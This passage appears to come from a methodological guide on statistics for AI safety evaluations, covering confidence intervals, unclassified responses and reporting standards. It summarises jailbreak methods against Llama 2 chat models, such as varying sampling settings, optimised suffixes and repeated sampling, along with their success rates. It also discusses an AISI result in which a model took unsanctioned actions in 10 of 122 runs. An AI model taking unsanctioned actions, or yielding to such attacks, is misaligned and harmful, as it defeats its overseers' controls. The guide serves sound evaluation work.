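Han uses Wilson intervals for single rates, Newcombe intervals and Fisher's test for differences, and the Benjamini–Hochberg correction for a stated family of six comparisons. To combine results from several models, Han uses the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test, which compares the conditions within each model before pooling, so that a difference in the mix of models isn't mistaken for an effect of the condition.

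The evaluator has to define the family of comparisons before looking at the results. Someone who runs twenty comparisons and reports the six most striking has to correct for all twenty. *Performance of Cloud-Hosted Large Vision-Language Models on the Japanese National Examination* instead gives a Wilson interval for each model's accuracy, states that it made no correction for multiple comparisons, and warns readers not to treat overlap between intervals as a formal comparison between models.

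### Comparing all three outcomes together

The alarm share falls from 75% in condition A to 67% in condition B. Newcombe's interval for the change runs from −33 to +21 percentage points, so the data are compatible with no change. The comparison would be unsound even with a larger sample, because the shares exclude 60% of the trials in condition A but only 40% in condition B.

Suppose the new instructions only made the model less vague. The 16 trials with classified responses in condition A have the same outcomes in condition B, and eight formerly vague responses become four alarms and four breaches. The alarm share falls from 75% to 67% although no alarm has turned into a breach. It could fall by the same amount if the instructions turned some alarms into breaches and some vague responses into alarms. We therefore can't tell from the shares alone whether the model has become less willing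 to report problems or more decisive.

The evaluator can avoid this by keeping all 40 trials in each condition and comparing the three outcomes:

| Outcome | Condition A (invented) | Condition B (invented) | Difference, with 95% Newcombe interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach | 4 (10%) | 8 (20%) | +10 points (−6 to +26) |
| Alarm | 12 (30%) | 16 (40%) | +10 points (−11 to +29) |
| Unclassified | 24 (60%) | 16 (40%) | −20 points (−39 to +2) |

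The differences add up to zero, so a reader can see that the extra breaches and alarms match the fall in unclassified responses. A chi-squared test compares all three rows at once. If the conditions were the same, each would be expected to have 6 breaches, 14 alarms and 20 unclassified responses. Squaring each count's distance from its expected value, dividing by the expected value and adding up the six results gives 3.5. With two degrees of freedom, the p-value is 0.17, so chance could still explain the whole pattern. (If any expected count is below about 5, an exact version of the test is safer.)

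If the conditions share prompts, the evaluator should also cross-tabulate the outcomes to see which vague responses became alarms and which became breaches.

### When attack success rates can be compared

Statistical tests only account for chance, and Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many comparisons of attack success rates would be misleading even with unlimited data. They say a meaningful comparison needs both *conceptual coherence*, which means that the two true rates are worth comparing, and *measurement validity*, which means that the observed rates measure those true rates. Comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another would lack conceptual coherence, however many patients took part.

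Their main example of incoherence is a published comparison of two methods for getting past the safeguards of Llama 2 13B Chat. One method, which varies the settings that control how the model chooses words, had a success rate of 89%. The other, which adds an optimised string of text to the request, had a success rate of 31%. But the first method had 392 attempts at each request and succeeded if the highest-scoring response was harmful, while the second was judged on a single response. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 will succeed 98% of the time, so the number of attempts alone could produce a gap of that size.

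Repeating a request many times can work nearly as well as a sophisticated attack. One team sent unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests drew at least one harmful response. The best of the 17 attacks in an earlier study had a reported success rate of 88% on that model, although the two studies used different graders. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) also found that the ranking of two attacks reversed when the testing protocol, including the number of attempts, changed.

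The prompts can also undermine validity. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities against the OpenAI policy they were meant to violate. Answering would clearly break the policy for one prompt, be borderline for seven and be clearly acceptable for two. A high success rate on such prompts is poor evidence that a model is unsafe.

Grading errors can also distort a comparison if they differ between models. In the paper's example, two models have the same true success rate, 50%, and the grader is 80% accurate on both. If it catches 76% of harmful responses from the first model and wrongly flags 16% of the harmless ones, the observed rate is 46%. If it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% for the second model, the observed rate is 60%. The paper also cites a real case in which a rule-based grader gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40%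 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT grader gave 64% and 36%, reversing the order. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the grader's accuracy separately for each model and attack.

In the strongest reply, Kaur accepts these criticisms but points out that a benchmark can still put an upper limit on one model's harm rate without any comparison.

The reply deals with incoherence, because a claim about one model doesn't depend on how anyone tested another. It is less effective against invalid measurement, because an upper limit for a single model is also wrong if the prompts are harmless or the grader misses harmful responses. The reply doesn't contradict Chouldechova and colleagues, who confine their argument to comparisons and accept that red teaming can still prove that a harmful behaviour exists.

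Evaluators who run both conditions themselves can meet the first requirement by using the same prompts, number of attempts and definition of success in each. Conditions A and B meet it if they share their eight prompts. The grader could still be less accurate in one condition, for example if the new instructions change how the model phrases its alarms, so the evaluator should hand-grade a random sample of responses from both.

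## Writing up the result and checking a published one

A reader with the right counts can redo every calculation above, including any the evaluator left out. The counts fit in one table, and evaluators can nearly always publish them, because doing so reveals nothing about the content of the prompts.

### Condition A in full

The table below is a minimum report for condition A, the invented test. It adds some invented details that the earlier calculations did not need, such as the causes of the 24 unclassified responses.

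| Item | Condition A (invented) |
|---|---|
| Trials | 40 (8 prompts, 5 runs each) |
| Breaches | 4 (one each on four prompts) |
| Alarms | 12 |
| Trials with both | 0 |
| Unclassified, known to be neither | 14 (9 vague questions, 5 refusals that did not mention the problem) |
| Unclassified, outcome unknown | 10 (6 cut off by the output limit, 4 on which two graders disagreed) |
| Breach rate | 4/40 = 10%, or up to 14/40 = 35% if every unknown outcome was a breach |
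| Alarm rate | 12/40 = 30%, or up to 22/40 = 55% if every unknown outcome was an alarm |
| 95% interval, breach rate | 4% to 50% |
| 95% interval, alarm rate | 18% to 69% |
| Interval method | Two-sided Wilson, from the lower limit for the lowest count to the upper limit for the highest |
| Same intervals if the within-prompt correlation is 0.5 | Breach rate 2% to 61%, alarm rate 12% to 77% |
| Alarms among classified responses | 12/16 = 75% |
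| Grader | A language model, which agreed with people on 18 of 20 breaches and 95 of 100 other responses |
| Counting rule | Fixed on 3 March, a week before the first trial, and not changed since |

The report separates the 24 unclassified responses by cause because only the 10 unknown outcomes widen the intervals.

The report gives two figures for the grader because a reader needs both sensitivity and specificity to correct the breach rate.

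The date the evaluator set the counting rule shows that they did not choose the denominator after seeing the results. If the rule changed during the test, the report should give the date of the change, the reason for it and the results under both versions.

Most readers will see only a sentence or two. Here are two ways to summarise the same data.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Misleading | The model raised the alarm in 75% of cases. |
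| Accurate | In 40 trials on eight prompts, the grader recorded 4 breaches and 12 alarms, and could not determine the outcome of 10 trials. Allowing for chance and for those 10 trials, the 95% interval is 4% to 50% for the breach rate and 18% to 69% for the alarm rate. |

The word "cases" makes the misleading version misleading, because most readers will take it to mean all the trials. Adding an interval would not fix this. Readers who see "75% (95% interval 51% to 90%)" are still likely to think that the model raises the alarm more often than not, although the alarm rate could be as low as 18%.

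The alarm share also depends on the 10 unknown outcomes. It would be 12 of 26 classified responses (46%) if all 10 were breaches, and 22 of 26 (85%) if all 10 were alarms.

### Digits, counts and labels

In a test of 40 trials, one more breach raises the breach rate by 2.5 percentage points, so the decimal in "10.0%" adds no useful precision. Whole percentages are enough for tests of up to several hundred trials. Rates below 1% are an exception, because rounding an upper limit of 0.57% to 1% increases it by about three-quarters.

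When a claim depends on a confidence limit, the evaluator should round the limit in the cautious direction. After 40 clean trials, the one-sided upper limit is 7.2%, which supports the claim that the breach rate is below 8% but not that it is below 7%.

Below about 20 trials, counts are better than percentages because they show the reader how little data there is. An increase from 3 successes in 10 trials to 6 in 10 sounds well established when it is reported as a success rate that doubled from 30% to 60%.

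Larger tests need both the count and the percentage, because rounding can hide the count even when the reader knows the number of trials. With 1,640 responses, each whole percentage covers about 16 different counts.

The label for an alarm share should include its denominator, as in "alarms among classified responses (12 of 16)". "Alarm rate" is wrong for this figure, and "alarm percentage" is ambiguous. The fraction of responses classified, 16 of 40, should appear next to the share. Shares and rates should be in separate table columns and on separate charts, since readers will compare percentages that appear side by side. The safest chart for condition A is a single bar of 40 trials, divided into breaches, alarms, trials with neither and unknown outcomes.

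### What current guidance asks for

Official guidance increasingly calls for confidence intervals but has much less on denominators. ISED, the Canadian government department that houses the country's AI Safety Institute, proposes in its note *What information should AI evaluators share?* that almost all evaluations include confidence intervals. The note's example is a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% interval from 74% to 89%. The note does not name a method, but the numbers match the Wilson interval and not the Wald interval, which would run from 76% to 90%.

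The note is slightly wrong to describe the interval as the range of scores to expect if the evaluator repeated the test with similar questions. Both the first score and the second vary by chance, so the second score would fall inside the first interval only about five times in six.

ISED also suggests that when two models score 83 and 87, overlapping intervals may leave no statistical reason to prefer the second model. Overlap is a poor test, but the conclusion is right in this example. If the two models answered separate sets of questions, Newcombe's interval for the difference would run from −6 to +14 points.

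The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published *Best Practice* in July 2026. The document has one line on the subject, in a list of common problems to fix while debugging a test. It recommends reporting uncertainty, for example with standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals. An evaluator could follow this advice and still mislead readers by reporting "0% ± 0" for 0 breaches in 20 trials, because the usual standard error for that result is zero.

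The network's document mainly covers tests of what models can do. It excludes the interpretation of results and tests of how models tend to behave, which include most tests of breaches and alarms. Much of its advice is still useful for those tests. It recommends running several trials per item, checking automated graders against people on a representative sample, and stating how the evaluator combined repeated trials into one score. It also recommends keeping full logs, which an evaluator can later use to find out why a response was unclassified.

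The document refers readers to a draft from the US government for more detail. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* opened that draft, NIST AI 800-2, for public comment from 30 January to 31 March 2026. The guidance is voluntary, and one of its three main parts covers analysing and reporting results. Like the network's document, it is limited to automated tests. (NIST AI 800-3, discussed above, is a separate publication.)

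Neither ISED nor the network gives a rule for responses that the grader could not classify. The network advises evaluators to look for formatting errors and subtle refusals and to sort them into categories, but only to improve the test. ISED asks for the formula or code behind each measure, which would show a careful reader that the alarm share leaves some responses out, but not how many. An evaluator could therefore follow both documents and publish an alarm share of 75% for condition A without mentioning the 24 unclassified responses.

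Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) recommends ways to design, run and report safety tests. In it, Anthropic acknowledges that calling a model safer than its predecessor means only that the model scored better on a particular set of tests. According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, the main reporting recommendations are to report statistical uncertainty, validate automated graders against human experts and document the test configuration.

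Anthropic warns against relying on refusal rates, because a model that refuses every question about self-harm would score well while failing to direct anyone to sources of help. Refusals therefore need their own line in the report, as in condition A.

Anthropic also recommends grading whole conversations. According to the newspaper Business Standard, a model fails if it gives an inappropriate response at any point in a simulated conversation. Each conversation is then one trial, and longer conversations give the model more chances to fail. If each response had an independent 2% chance of being inappropriate, the model would fail 10% of five-response conversations and 18% of ten-response ones. A failure rate per conversation is hard to interpret unless the report also gives the number of responses in each.

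### A benchmark that marks incomplete rates

In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) show how to report excluded responses without cluttering a table. They tested 33 systems that screen prompts and responses for harmful content. Some are language models that answer "harmful" or "not harmful" but sometimes give no usable answer.

The tables put an asterisk next to every rate that excludes responses without a verdict. A separate column gives the number of prompts that received a verdict, and an appendix covers the missing ones. Each rate is marked separately, because a system can have a complete detection rate and an incomplete false-positive rate. The asterisk also shows gaps that the verdict counts can hide, since those counts are rounded averages over five repetitions. GPT-5 nano's count on one data set is 1,300 out of 1,300, but the asterisk shows that at least one verdict was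 missing.

Waibl and colleagues also state that they counted a prompt as a "harmful" verdict when the model's provider blocked it before the model could answer. This makes sense for a screening system, because the prompt was stopped. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the provider blocked about 42 of the 100 prompts on harm to minors in each repetition. Counting those blocks as misses would lower the system's detection rate from 92.1% to about 88%.

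In the table for screening prompts, gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, has the largest gap between prompts given and verdicts returned. It gave a verdict on an average of 1,124 of 1,400 prompts and detected 61.9% of the harmful ones, with an interval from 58.5% to 65.1%. The 1,124 includes both harmful and benign prompts, so it does not directly show how many of each kind lacked verdicts.

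A reader can estimate from the width of the Wilson interval that between about 825 and 850 of the 1,100 harmful prompts had a verdict. About 90% or more of the 276 missing verdicts were therefore on harmful prompts, which make up only 79% of the data set. Dropping the missing verdicts probably affected the result, since they were more common on the prompts that the system was supposed to catch.

The detection rate falls to about 47% if the missing verdicts count as failures to detect harm, and rises to about 71% if they count as detections. The lower rate applies to a company whose software lets a prompt through when no verdict arrives, and the higher rate applies if the software blocks it. A table with separate verdict counts for harmful and benign prompts would have made this calculation easier, but most published results do not include enough information to do it.

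Waibl and colleagues ran the content-moderation tests five times, but their intervals match a sample of 1,100 harmful prompts rather than 5,500 responses. This cautious choice is right for a claim about harmful prompts in general.

### Checking a published result: 10 of 122 runs

Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests reading safety evaluations the way scientists read laboratory papers, by asking what the experiment measured and which claims the measurement supports. A good result to practise on comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which in August 2026 reported 19 unsanctioned actions (actions the model had no permission to take) in 10 of 122 runs.

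The first step is to match the numerator to the denominator. The report counts both actions and runs. If a breach is a run with at least one unsanctioned action, there were 10 breaches in 122 trials:

10/122 = 8.2%

The 95% Wilson interval is 4.5% to 14.4%, and the Clopper–Pearson interval is 4.0% to 14.6%. An evaluator who calls such runs rare would have to allow for a rate as high as about one in seven.

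The breach rate is 8.2%, because 10 of the 122 runs had a breach. Dividing the 19 actions by 122 gives 15.6%, which is too high because it counts some runs more than once. The breach rate would be the same whether nine runs had two actions each and one had a single action, or one run had ten actions and the other nine had one each.

The figure can be read as an average of 0.16 unsanctioned actions per run, but it is not a proportion, so the Wilson formula does not apply to it.

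The result establishes that such actions can happen. A reader needs more than these three numbers to treat 8.2% as an estimate of how often they happen. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| What the reader needs | How it could change the result |
|---|---|
| How AISI chose the 122 runs | If it reviewed them because they looked suspicious, the rate in ordinary runs could be far lower |
| Runs in which the model could have taken an unsanctioned action | If only 61 runs offered the opportunity, the rate among them would be 16% |
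| Runs left out of the 122 | If 20 more runs had unknown outcomes, the rate would be between 7% and 21% |
| Runs and breaches for each scenario | If repetition doubled the variance, the interval would be 3.6% to 17.8% |
| How reviewers identified the actions, and how many they missed | If they caught half of the runs with a breach and made no false identifications, the true rate would be about 16% |
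| Runs in which the model reported the problem | Without this count, a reader cannot calculate an alarm rate or an alarm share |

The number of runs for each model may matter most, because a pooled rate can hide large differences. Suppose two models had 61 runs each and all 10 breaches came from one of them. That model's breach rate would be 16%, with a Wilson interval from 9% to 28%. The other model's rate would be 0%, with an interval from 0% to 6%. The pooled rate of 8.2% would be below the first model's interval and above the second's.
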